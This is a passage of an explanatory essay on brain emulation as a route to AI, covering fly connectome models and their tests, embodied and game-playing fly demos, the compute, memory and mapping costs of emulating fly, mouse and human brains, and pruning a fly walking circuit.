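Grooming was a more independent test of the model than feeding, because the researchers had tuned the constant on feeding. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. These counts suggest that both groups should excite it. Only the first group did so robustly in the model, and recordings from live flies showed the same. The model suggests that three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal. Nobody had tested this explanation in the animal when the paper came out. The whole-brain model is useful here because it includes these inhibitory neurons, which a study of the direct connection would have ignored.

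### Where 91% and 95% come from

In the paper, 91% of 164 predictions from the model, nearly all of them about feeding or grooming, agreed with experiments on real flies. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is a senior scientist, has put the model's accuracy at 95%. Human Progress reposted that claim, and Futurism presented it as a finding of the research.

A single screen tested most of those predictions. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in live flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis extended. The model had predicted that 11 types would make it extend, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it had ruled out, 4 also did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, which is probably the source of the press figure. It was right on 84% of the predictions outside the screen.

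Both headline numbers make the model look slightly better than it is, since most neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis. Only 14 of the 106 types moved it, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. A fairer summary is that the model found 10 of the 14 with one false alarm. Eleven types picked at random would typically have included only one or two of the 14, so this is still a strong result for a model with one free parameter.

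The exact value of that parameter doesn't matter much. Accuracy fell to 88% when the researchers raised it by 30%, and to 85% when they lowered it by the same amount. The signs of the connections matter more. Fly neurons that release glutamate can either excite or inhibit, and the researchers assumed that they always inhibit. When they assumed the opposite, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the screen's false alarm rate rose from 1% to 16%. The model therefore depends on some chemistry as well as wiring, although people often describe it as running on wiring alone.

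Several of the model's mistakes have understandable causes. Every neuron starts out silent, so an inhibitory neuron has no effect unless other neurons are active. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in live flies but not in the model, and the researchers suspect that it works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model also missed Usnea, a cell type that flies need for feeding. Shiu and colleagues guessed that Usnea uses neuropeptides. In Usnea only, they blocked an enzyme that neurons need to process neuropeptides, and the flies behaved as if the whole cell type had been silenced. This is only mild evidence for detail-first work, because the researchers already knew enough about neuropeptides to suspect them straight away.

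On balance, the fly results favour starting with a coarse model, at least for reflexes. Shiu and colleagues left dendrites out of their model and still got most of the feeding circuit right. Collins (2018) had argued, reasonably at the time, in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* that an effective insect emulation would require realistic models of the processing in dendrites. Shiu and colleagues had no compartment model of the same brain to compare with theirs, so it is unknown how much the missing detail would have helped. They also advise against trusting the model's absolute firing rates, or using it where neuromodulators play a large role.

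The paper includes a control with randomly shuffled connection weights. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every run with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 with the shuffled ones. The signal therefore depends on how this particular brain is connected, and not just on its size or the overall distribution of its weights. But this test is fairly easy to pass, because a signal from a few taste cells is unlikely to reach one particular neuron among 127,400 in a scrambled network. A harder test would shuffle only the connections within a region, or between similar cell types, and count how many of the 164 predictions still held.

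Collins describes an older control that supports the same conclusion. Flysim, a rough model of more than 20,000 fly neurons, had more varied firing and was less prone to runaway activity than a copy with randomised connections. This is evidence that real wiring keeps a network in a healthy state, but it falls far short of showing that the network computes anything useful.

### Training what the wiring leaves out

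Another way to deal with missing data is to learn it. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. These neurons mostly don't spike, so the model uses graded voltages. The researchers kept the measured wiring fixed and learned 734 parameters, which set how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. Without the connectome, they would have had to estimate well over a million parameters.

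The researchers found the 734 numbers with standard deep learning methods. They trained the fly network to estimate optic flow in video clips, which is how fast and in which direction each part of the image is moving. A small second network converted the fly network's activity into an estimate. It received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion without the fly network. The researchers never trained on recordings from real neurons.

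The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten that did best on the task with 26 published studies of living flies. Biologists know for 32 of the cell types whether they respond more to brightening or to darkening, and the typical prediction across the models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 neurons are the ones that respond to motion in a particular direction.

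To find out which ingredient was responsible for what, Lappalainen and colleagues trained further models with some of the information missing:

| Information in the model | Brightening or darkening | Responds to direction | Which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random values for the 734 numbers | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Connections and signs, but no synapse counts, trained | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
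| Only which cell types connect, trained | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The second row is the most informative for the staged path. Wiring and signs are enough, without training, to predict whether a cell prefers light or dark. Predicting motion detection, the circuit's function, also takes training that starts from detailed wiring. In another test, the researchers gave all excitatory neurons one shared set of values and all inhibitory neurons another. The predictions became about as poor as with random values, although uniform neurons worked for feeding in Shiu and colleagues' model.

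Good performance on the task was also weak evidence that a model worked as the fly does. The 50 models fell into three groups by how one type of T4 neuron responded. In the best group, which had an average error of 5.297, the neuron preferred upward motion, as it does in the fly. In the next group, which had an average error of 5.316, it preferred downward motion. So a model can get the neuron's preferred direction backwards and perform less than half a percent worse. Either model would suit an engineer who only wants optic flow, but a neuroscientist would need a recording to choose between them. A single recording can help with other cell types too, since selecting the models with the correct T4 response also gave the correct responses in two of the cell types that feed into it.

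The method's success on other brains may depend on how densely they are connected. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, hid the connection strengths, and tried to use the wiring and the task to recover how each neuron responds. The recovered responses had a correlation of 0.85 with the true ones when 10% of the possible connections were present, but only 0.38 when 80% were. Adding a noisy estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at any density. Real brains are sparsely connected, which is encouraging for the method.

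A bigger obstacle is that modelers have to know what the circuit is for. Vision researchers have studied motion detection in flies for decades, so the choice of task was easy. Researchers have not agreed on such a task for most of the mammalian cortex, and a developer who could specify one for general intelligence might not need to model the cortex.

### Giving the fly a body

Neither of these fly models controls a body, but in March 2026 Eon Systems announced that it had connected one to a simulated fly. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the result the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours, and the video shows a fly walking, grooming and feeding. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest and calls the fly a work in progress. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the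 brain model was based on the 2024 work by Shiu and colleagues. The new part was the connection to the body, and Eon had not released the code for it at the time.

*No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* describes how that connection works. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gets dust on its antennae, the software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the software then reads the activity of a small set of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. It uses that activity to direct NeuroMechFly, an existing physics model of a fly. Eon's team chose those descending neurons by hand.

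In a real fly, the brain sends commands to the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, where other circuits turn them into leg movements. The brain model has no nerve cord, so the body software has to supply the steps. The signal to walk may also come from outside the brain model. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes an attempt to replicate the demonstration, which suggested that Eon's simulation forces a neuron called P9 to fire and that this firing makes the body go forward. The attempt had begun with the hope that the taste of sugar made the fly walk towards its food.

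The wiring therefore plays a real but limited part, carrying signals from the sensors for sugar or dust to the neurons that start feeding or grooming. Shiu and colleagues had already shown this without a body. People chose the inputs and outputs, and existing software moves the limbs. Wissner-Gross argued that going from a fly to a mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind", and Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. But connecting a brain model to a body by hand for a few reflexes is weak support for that claim, and the mouse adds a new difficulty. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that flies have brains that are very similar to one another and in which the wiring drives behaviour, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning.

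Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton responded with what they called a digital sphinx. As The Transmitter reported, they connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to the body of a fly and trained the combination, which walked with a very natural-looking gait. A worm has no legs and moves by wiggling, so none of its wiring evolved to coordinate legs. The trained link between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's joints produced the gait.

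The sphinx serves as a control with the wrong wiring, and it is more instructive than a control with shuffled wiring. It shows that when a demonstration includes a trained controller, realistic movement is no evidence that the connectome matters. This applies equally to controllers that use the fly's own connectome as their architecture and learn to walk by reinforcement learning. It applies less directly to Eon's fly, which the company says does not rely on a policy trained this way, and where the problem is instead the hand-made links.

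### The male connectome and the video games

A newer connectome removes one of these reasons for hand-made links. In September 2026, *Cell* published the wiring of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons. HHMI Janelia, an American research campus, mapped it with help from Google. The map includes the ventral nerve cord. Mineault calls this a potential game changer for simulation, because a model can now run from the brain through the nerve cord to the neurons that move the body. In principle, the fly's own circuits could now generate the leg movements.

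The first follow-ups were a wave of internet videos in which the fly's brain appeared to play video games. Gizmodo (2026) described one project in which each frame of the shooter *Doom* stimulates sensory neurons and software translates the neural activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the software stimulates two dopamine neurons as a training signal. In another project, the fly network played *Super Mario 64*, and the video showed Mario jumping and repeatedly running into walls.

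Mineault looked for the source code behind such demonstrations and concluded that most of those he could find did not contain a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of a fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said that it was overtrained on one song and didn't generalise to others because it made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a very flexible controller on top of the connectome, or used training to change the connectome itself. Mineault says that in these projects "the connectome is beside the point". He considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

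These projects are still useful because games are a task outside biology, and the developers have already connected the models to the games, as a serious test would require. Someone could replace the fly's wiring with a shuffled version that has the same number of connections per neuron, repeat the same training, and compare the scores. If the scores were equal, the fly's wiring would be contributing nothing. Without that comparison, we would learn little about flies even from a model that played *Doom* excellently.

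### Tests on problems outside biology

These models already work as testbeds for neuroscience. For example, other researchers have used Shiu and colleagues' model to identify neurons that regulate walking. The staged path would also require developers to change the neural model, find changes that make it better at a task people care about, and carry those changes into a new design. There is no clear case of anyone doing this with a worm or fly model.

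Lappalainen and colleagues came fairly close to an engineering test, since optic flow is a standard problem in computer vision. Their trained networks estimated it better than the same networks with random values, and better than the small translating network alone. But they wanted to know how well each version predicted the activity of real neurons. An engineer would instead want to alter the wiring, retrain the network, and see whether its error falls below that of an ordinary network of the same size.

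Reservoir computing offers a more direct comparison. A reservoir is a pool of artificial neurons with fixed, usually random, connections. Input sets off activity that continues in the pool for a while, and training adjusts only the final step that reads out an answer. This makes it easy to swap in different connections without changing anything else. *The Connectome of a Fly as a Computational Reservoir* (European Space Agency, 2024) describes a project to use the fly's connectome as the pool.

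In experiments with reservoirs of this kind, the fly's wiring overfitted less than a standard reservoir, meaning that it was less likely to fit accidental features of its training data. The difference was largest on problems where overfitting was already common. The researchers also built two hybrids. One kept the fly's pattern of connections but gave them random strengths, and the other kept the strengths but connected the neurons at random. Both the pattern and the strengths contributed to the reduction in overfitting.

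This is the best evidence so far that a connectome can help with a problem unrelated to flies, and unlike the game demonstrations it comes with proper controls. The evidence is still modest. A standard reservoir is a weak baseline because its connections are random, and beating one doesn't show that the fly's wiring could compete with a network whose connections are all trained. The researchers also used the connectome as a ready-made part. They didn't go on to find which feature of the wiring reduces overfitting and build that feature into a network that doesn't use the connectome, which is the step the staged path requires.

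The other gap is learning from experience. Shiu and colleagues' model is a frozen emulation, and Lappalainen and colleagues' model learns only during training. The *Doom* project's dopamine signal is an attempt to fill this gap, and Mineault expects that some real science may come out of such experiments. Until one succeeds, these models can help explain reflexes and early vision, but they offer little to anyone studying how a brain acquires a new skill.

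## What a neural testbed costs

Part of the case for starting with a copied brain is financial. To design an intelligent machine from first principles, researchers must discover what intelligence requires, and no amount of funding guarantees that they will. A team that copies a brain needs scans, measurements and computers instead. These are expensive, but a sponsor can buy more of them, and many of their prices have fallen steeply.

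The argument depends on Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that a brain can be copied with little understanding of how the whole works. It also shows only that a sponsor could buy a copy, not that the copy would be cheap. Developers have to pay to map the brain's wiring, fit the parameters that the wiring doesn't reveal, and run experiments. Mapping and fitting are mostly one-time costs, so an expensive map can pay for itself if enough people experiment on it. Experiments add a cost for every run, and this cost is the easiest of the three to estimate.

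### One second of a simulated brain

Most brain simulations advance in small, fixed steps of time and update every neuron and synapse at each step. The usual measure of the computing speed this takes is FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. For the synapses alone it comes to:

FLOP/s = synapses × steps per second × operations per step

Zanichelli and colleagues assume steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which makes 10,000 a second. In the more detailed of their two scenarios, each synapse has a stock of resources that runs down with use and then recovers, and updating it takes about eight operations. For a human brain with 170 trillion synapses, that gives:

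1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁴ × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Neurons account for only 2% of the total computation. Each has five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley equations and needs about 3.5 million operations a second, so 86 billion of them need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Replacing detailed neurons with point neurons in a simulation of this kind saves almost no computation, because the computer spends nearly all its time on synapses.

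The same rule applies to smaller brains. Emulating a fly brain takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s, assuming a generous 124 million synapses, more than double the roughly 50 million in the FlyWire connectome. For the mouse, the survey's companion site, *Research Report* (2025), lists about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre and a brain volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, which gives roughly 2.2 × 10¹¹ synapses and 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That density is close to what researchers found in one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, so the total could be well off if other regions have different densities.

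The table converts these figures into numbers of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work. The counts are based on a chip like Nvidia's H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory and performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second, and on 16 bytes of memory per synapse.

| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| FLOP/s for real time | 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
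| GPUs needed for the arithmetic | 0.15 | 260 | 200,000 |
| Memory for the synapses | 2 gigabytes | 3.5 terabytes | 2.7 petabytes |
| GPUs needed to hold them | Under 1 | 44 | 34,000 |

Zanichelli and colleagues reach broadly the same conclusions. They expect a fly to fit on one GPU and a mouse on a fairly small cluster, while a human brain would take something like Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s. But two of their figures are too favourable. One is a caption's estimate of around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the mouse, which is about what 70 million neurons need without any synapses. Adding the synapses raises the requirement more than a hundredfold.

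The other figure is the speed of Colossus, which they put at over 10²⁰ FLOP/s in theory. An H100 reaches its share of that only when it uses its specialized circuits to multiply large, dense tables of numbers, as in training a language model. Connections in a brain are sparse and irregular, so a simulation can't use those circuits. On ordinary arithmetic, 100,000 H100s reach about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or twice that if the simulation stores its numbers at lower precision. That is just short of what simulating a human brain requires.

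All these numbers could be far too low. Both scenarios leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulators and glia. If a faithful model needed hundreds of compartments per neuron, costs would rise in proportion. The 2008 roadmap's estimates run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of average activity to 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Participants in the Oxford workshop mostly thought the necessary level of detail lay between a spiking network, estimated at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a model that includes the cell's metabolism, estimated at 10²⁵.

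### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

The GPU counts based on arithmetic are too low because each chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. At each step, the chip has to fetch a synapse's 16 bytes to do eight operations on them. An H100 can read about three terabytes a second, enough for some 190 billion synapse updates, which use only about 2% of its arithmetic capacity. At that reading speed, simulating a human brain in real time would take about 9 million GPUs instead of 200,000. Even the fly would run six or seven times slower than real time on one chip, though that is no great problem for a testbed.

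The mismatch has been growing for decades. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while the speed of reading memory has risen 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory. Each new generation of hardware therefore helps brain simulation less than the gain in arithmetic speed suggests.

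Communication between chips is a separate problem. When a simulation is too big for one chip, a spike on one chip has to reach synapses on many others, and all the chips have to stay synchronized. In a real-time simulation, they have a ten-thousandth of a second for each step. Adding chips speeds up the arithmetic but increases the number of chips each spike may have to reach.

An event-driven simulation avoids most of this by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire about once a second, the computer updates each synapse once a second instead of 10,000 times. Each update takes more operations, perhaps 100, because the program must calculate how far the synapse has recovered since the last spike. The total for the human brain's synapses still falls about 800-fold, to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The detailed neurons still need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s because their voltages change continuously,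 so they now account for nearly all the computation.

At that point the choice of neuron model does matter. Integrate-and-fire neurons need at most about 40 operations per millisecond, which would bring the human total down to roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, some 700 times below the original figure. So coarse neurons save computation mainly when the software is event-driven, and most brain simulation software for GPUs is not. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that the savings shrink in large, densely connected networks that fire often, because tracking events adds its own computational load.

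No such trick reduces the memory needed to store the synapses, because an inactive synapse takes up as much memory as an active one. Once the arithmetic is efficient, the memory requirement determines how many chips are needed.

### What a human emulation would cost per hour

In a 2026 memo on an online forum, one author estimated that running a human emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips. The estimate starts from the same detailed scenario and adds plasticity. At a central figure of 20,000 chips and a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour. Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendices containing the detailed calculations, so they are worth checking.

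The memo puts the state of the synapses at 3 to 5 petabytes, more than in the table because learning requires extra numbers for each synapse. Storing that much at 80 gigabytes a chip takes 37,500 to 62,500 chips, which cost $75,000 to $125,000 an hour. The memo's lower figures depend on compressing the state to one or two petabytes, mainly by deleting at least the weakest half of the synapses. According to the memo, nobody has validated this for detailed brain simulations. Some newer chips hold 288 gigabytes, so 10,000 to 17,000 of them could store the state without deleting any synapses, but they also cost more to rent. The $40,000 figure is the right order of magnitude, but probably two or three times too low for hardware of that class.

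The closest thing to a real example is a 2024 project at Fudan University in China. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how the researchers simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs at 1/120 of real speed. At that speed, five minutes of brain time would have taken ten hours and cost about $280,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The researchers cut the average number of synapses per neuron to 600, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain.

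Whether these prices are low for a testbed depends on the experiment. Suppose researchers want to silence a million sets of neurons, one set at a time, and watch each response for one second. On a fly model, this would cost around $3,600 on a single rented GPU, even at the slow speed calculated above. On a human emulation at $40,000 an hour, it would cost about $11 million, which a rich laboratory could afford.

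Experiments on learning would cost much more. Giving a generic human brain eighteen years of experience at $40,000 an hour would cost $6.3 billion. The memo's author thinks an emulation might run at up to five times real speed on the same chips, which would cut this to about $1.3 billion and less than four years. A developer who wanted to know whether a different learning rule works better would have to pay for a second upbringing.

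Cheap runs may also produce little insight. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) describes a test in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, the 6502. They could observe and alter every part of it as often as they liked. They found interesting patterns in the data but could not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. Neuroscientists have better methods for some circuits, such as the fly's feeding neurons, but copying a brain without understanding it doesn't automatically lead to understanding.

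### Why Carlsmith's figure is so much lower

Carlsmith's report is better known for concluding, after consultations with more than 30 experts, that a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could probably match the brain on any cognitive task if it had the right software. That is about 14,000 times less than the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s needed for a human emulation. A single H100 can already reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, based on the theoretical peak that Zanichelli and colleagues give for Colossus.

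The two numbers measure different things. Carlsmith asks how much computing would be enough for a machine to do what the brain does, whatever goes on inside it. He compares this to planning a new bridge by counting the bricks in an old one, which shows how many bricks are enough, though perhaps not the fewest that would do. Unlike the new bridge, which doesn't have to look like the old one, an emulation has to work the way the brain does.

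Much of the gap, though, comes from how each calculation counts operations. In the shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith starts from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second per neuron, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 operations per arrival, and 100 to a million operations a second for each neuron's decision to fire, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This method is event-driven, meaning that it counts synaptic operations only when a spike arrives. When the emulation is also event-driven, the compute it needs falls to about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with detailed neurons and 2 × 10¹⁶ with simple ones. The figure for simple neurons is 20 times Carlsmith's central figure.

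Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. One reason to expect a figure that high was a deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a single neuron, which could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. Spieler and colleagues have since imitated the same cell with about a two-hundredth as many parameters, which weakens that reason. Carlsmith also thought the reasons for going below the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s were stronger than the reasons for going above it. Evolution had to build brains that could grow, stay small and run on little energy, and it could never redesign them from scratch.

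Carlsmith's estimate assumes that memory and communication are not limits, though in practice they often are. It also assumes that the right software exists. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s really is enough, the software is what is missing today, and supporters of the staged path can reasonably claim that a costly, inefficient brain emulation is one way to find it.

### The price of a wiring map

Mapping small brains has become much cheaper per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. At those rates, the whole worm cost about $5 million, and a zebrafish larva, with 300 times as many neurons, costs around $10 million.

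Most of the saving came from proofreading, in which people correct software's errors in tracing neurons through the images. A 2018 project that traced fly neurons by hand took 11.2 hours per neuron. At that rate, 140,000 neurons would have taken nearly 800 person-years. The FlyWire team used automatic tracing and needed 33 person-years of proofreading.

Mammals are harder because their neurons are larger and branch in more complicated ways. Correcting the nearby branches of one output fibre in the mouse cortex took about 40 hours of work, or $400 at outsourced wages. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a whole mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million to image and another $7 to $21 billion to proofread, and would take up to 17 years.

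Asimov Press now describes a way to make the same map in about five years for $100 million, using three advances. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue about twentyfold, so cheaper light microscopes can replace electron microscopes. Protein barcodes give each neuron its own colour, which makes its branches easier to follow. PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, does much of the proofreading.

A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, so $100 million comes to about $1.40 per neuron, a seventieth of the zebrafish price. That seems implausibly low, although the proofreading could roughly fit within the budget. PATHFINDER can reportedly proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain would take around 6.5 million hours, or $65 million at $10 an hour. This leaves $35 million for everything else, including imaging, for which the Wellcome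 estimate was at least $200 million.

The barcodes are the least certain part. Zanichelli and colleagues say that whole-brain mapping with them is not yet possible, because viruses must carry the barcodes into the neurons and one of the better viruses reaches only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells. PATHFINDER's performance was reported in a preprint and measured on unusually good images. The $100 million is best read as a target, and reaching it would require several separate improvements together.

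Even at the target price, a human brain would be far too expensive. It is about 3,000 times larger than a mouse's, according to the volumes in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), so it would cost $300 billion at the same price per unit of tissue. The forum memo's estimate for the imaging is only about $4 billion, but it assumes much faster microscopes than anyone now uses for this work.

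One cost advantage of a generic brain is that everyone can use the same map. Others have already paid for the fly's published connectome, so the next developer can use it for free.

### The cost nobody can estimate

Zanichelli and colleagues give no figure for the cost of fitting because it varies with the model, the data and the method, and nobody has published benchmarks to generalise from. Modellers used to tune a few values by hand until the simulated voltages looked right. Later they used genetic algorithms, which keep the best of many random variations. Some newer simulators can calculate which way to adjust every parameter at once, as in training ordinary neural networks. These methods replace skilled labour with computing, as expected from the copying argument.

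They only work if there is data to fit to, though. Shiu and colleagues had to fit one parameter for the fly and Lappalainen and colleagues had to fit 734, and both could compare their results with decades of earlier work on fly circuits. Nothing comparable exists for most of a mammal's brain, where researchers can record at most about a million neurons at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent researchers from recording every neuron in a mammal for the foreseeable future, whatever the budget.

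Learning rules are the most expensive part to work out. The forum memo describes a hypothetical experiment that would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them after a set time and measure their molecules. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 to $10 billion. The memo leaves open how many measurements would be needed.

The argument from money starts to fail when nobody can record what a neuron does. The modeller then has to infer it from the neuron's shape and molecules, which takes a theory of how structure determines function. There are hopeful signs, such as a 2021 study of mouse cortex in which a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength. But somebody had to discover that relationship, and a complete set of such relationships would be much of the insight that copying the brain was supposed to make unnecessary. One or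 two crude assumptions are enough to fill the gaps for a fly, but it is not clear that they will be enough for a mouse.

### Compared with training an ordinary network

The copying argument was strongest when the alternative was to write an intelligent program by hand. Developers now train networks instead, and Carlsmith points out that training "turns computation and data (along with other resources) into software" nobody would know how to write directly. Copying offers the same advantage, but a trained network needs no scan and no measurements of living tissue. Its developers can change its size, wiring or learning rule whenever they like. It also uses the dense arithmetic that GPUs do best, and companies have spent a decade developing software to spread such training across many chips.

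Training also takes a lot of computation. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, and Carlsmith notes that training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times more. By the step-by-step arithmetic above, 10¹⁹ operations would run a fly brain for nearly twelve days of simulated time, a mouse brain for about nine minutes, and a human brain for less than one second. The computation needed to train one modest network would therefore let a developer do far more with a fly testbed than with a human one, where it would allow almost nothing.

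The difference is just as large once the network is in use. Carlsmith calculates that a good image classifier could keep up with human vision, at ten pictures a second, on about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, and simulating even 1% step by step would take around 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is 10 million times more. The comparison is unfair to the cortex, which also helps to predict and to guide movement, and which was better than the classifiers of 2020 at recognising unusual images. But the gap would still be large after a big correction for this.

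The best reply is that a copied brain comes already trained. Evolution and a lifetime of experience set its connections, so the developer pays only for the scan. Copying an adult human would save an enormous amount of money if the copy were accurate enough to keep what the original had learned. The saving would be much smaller for a generic brain, which has only what evolution supplied and would still need its billion-dollar upbringing. A fly relies mostly on inherited wiring, but it has few skills that anyone would pay for.

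Ordinary training has also gone further than copying the connectome in making a simulated fly move. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a detailed fly body and trained an ordinary network to control it, partly by imitating real flies. The simulated fly learned to walk, make rapid turns in flight, hold its height over uneven ground and steer through winding trenches. No connectome model has done anything similar without a trained or hand-built controller.

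So the answer depends on what the testbed is for. A trained network can't show which neurons make a fly eat, however much is spent on it, and the neural model is by far the cheaper place to look. This should hold for other small brains, although the first model of each will be costly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts a full emulation project for an animal with fewer than a million neurons in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and running the model must account for very little of that.

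If the aim is a useful machine, the neural testbed isn't clearly cheaper today at any brain size. A mouse-scale testbed would need a map that doesn't exist and measurements that nobody can yet make. At human scale, the running costs alone are too high for any experiment that involves years of learning. An insect is the most likely exception, because the fly's map is free and a long series of experiments costs a few thousand dollars. Someone would still have to find a job that the fly's circuits do well and that a trained network of similar size does worse.

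## From a working copy to a simpler design

Once a developer has a neural model that does something useful, the next step on the staged path is to keep what the model does and get rid of its neurons. *A Connectome Based Hexagonal Lattice Convolutional Network Model* (2018), which introduces a model of the fly's visual system, notes that networks with very different wiring can compute the same function. This gives some mathematical reason for optimism, because a brain's circuit is probably not the only one that can do its job. But it doesn't guarantee that any alternative is simpler, or that anyone can find one that is.

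### What has to stay the same

A table of products up to 12 × 12 has 144 entries. It can replace a person who multiplies, as long as neither number is above 12. A program for long multiplication can also handle larger numbers, and takes only a few lines of code. But neither the table nor the program could learn division from worked examples, as a child can.

"Useful behaviour" is ambiguous in the same way for a neural model. A developer who only wants the right outputs on a fixed set of tasks can discard anything that doesn't change those outputs, including all plasticity. One who also wants sensible responses to new situations has to keep the structure that produces them, and tests on the fixed tasks won't show whether that structure is still there. If the aim is a machine that learns, the redesign needs a learning rule and enough adjustable parts for it to change. It doesn't need anything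 the copy had learned, which in an adult human might account for much of the intricate wiring. So a learning machine may take less design work than one that behaves like an adult from the start, even if it has to be just as large.

General intelligence depends more on learning than on performing any particular set of tasks. The insect models that researchers have simplified so far don't learn, so they test only the easier forms of separability.

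### Removing parts

The most direct method is to silence one part of the model, run the model again and measure how much worse it performs. The developer leaves the part out if performance drops only slightly and restores it otherwise. They repeat this until removing any remaining part would hurt performance too much.

Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, applied this method to 4,604 neurons that control the fly's front legs. Their model uses firing rates instead of spikes, and they drew the unknown cell properties at random from plausible ranges. A steady signal into DNg100, a neuron that makes flies walk, produced rhythmic activity in the leg motor neurons without any training. The researchers scored the rhythm from 0 to 1, then silenced interneurons one at a time, favouring the least active. If the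 score stayed above 0.5, they left the neuron out.

In 62% of 1,024 runs, the procedure ended with the same three interneurons. One excites a second, the second excites a third, and the third inhibits the first two. Their activity falls, the inhibition fades, and the cycle starts again.

Reducing thousands of neurons to three greatly simplified the model but removed its control of speed. In the full model, a stronger signal into DNg100 made the rhythm faster, and the researchers confirmed in headless flies that stronger stimulation makes the legs step faster. In the three-neuron circuit, the strength of the signal no longer affects the frequency. The procedure only checked for a rhythm, so it could discard the neurons that control speed.

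Pruning also removed the backup neurons. Silencing the inhibitory neuron in the full model did not stop the rhythm, because other inhibitory neurons took over. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) retested the pruned circuit with 32 new sets of random cell properties. The circuit kept its rhythm every time, but lost it whenever any one of the three interneurons was removed.

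Testing parts one by one can miss backups altogether. If two neurons can replace each other, silencing either costs nothing and silencing both costs everything. Mahdavi and colleagues measure this with an interaction score for neurons i and j:

γ = L(neither) + L(both) − L(i) − L(j)

Here L is the loss after removing the neurons in brackets. A pair of perfect backups scores 0 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The main pair in the pruned walking circuit scores −0.89, because removing either neuron alone does all the damage. A developer who ranked neurons by individual importance would delete both members of a backup pair.

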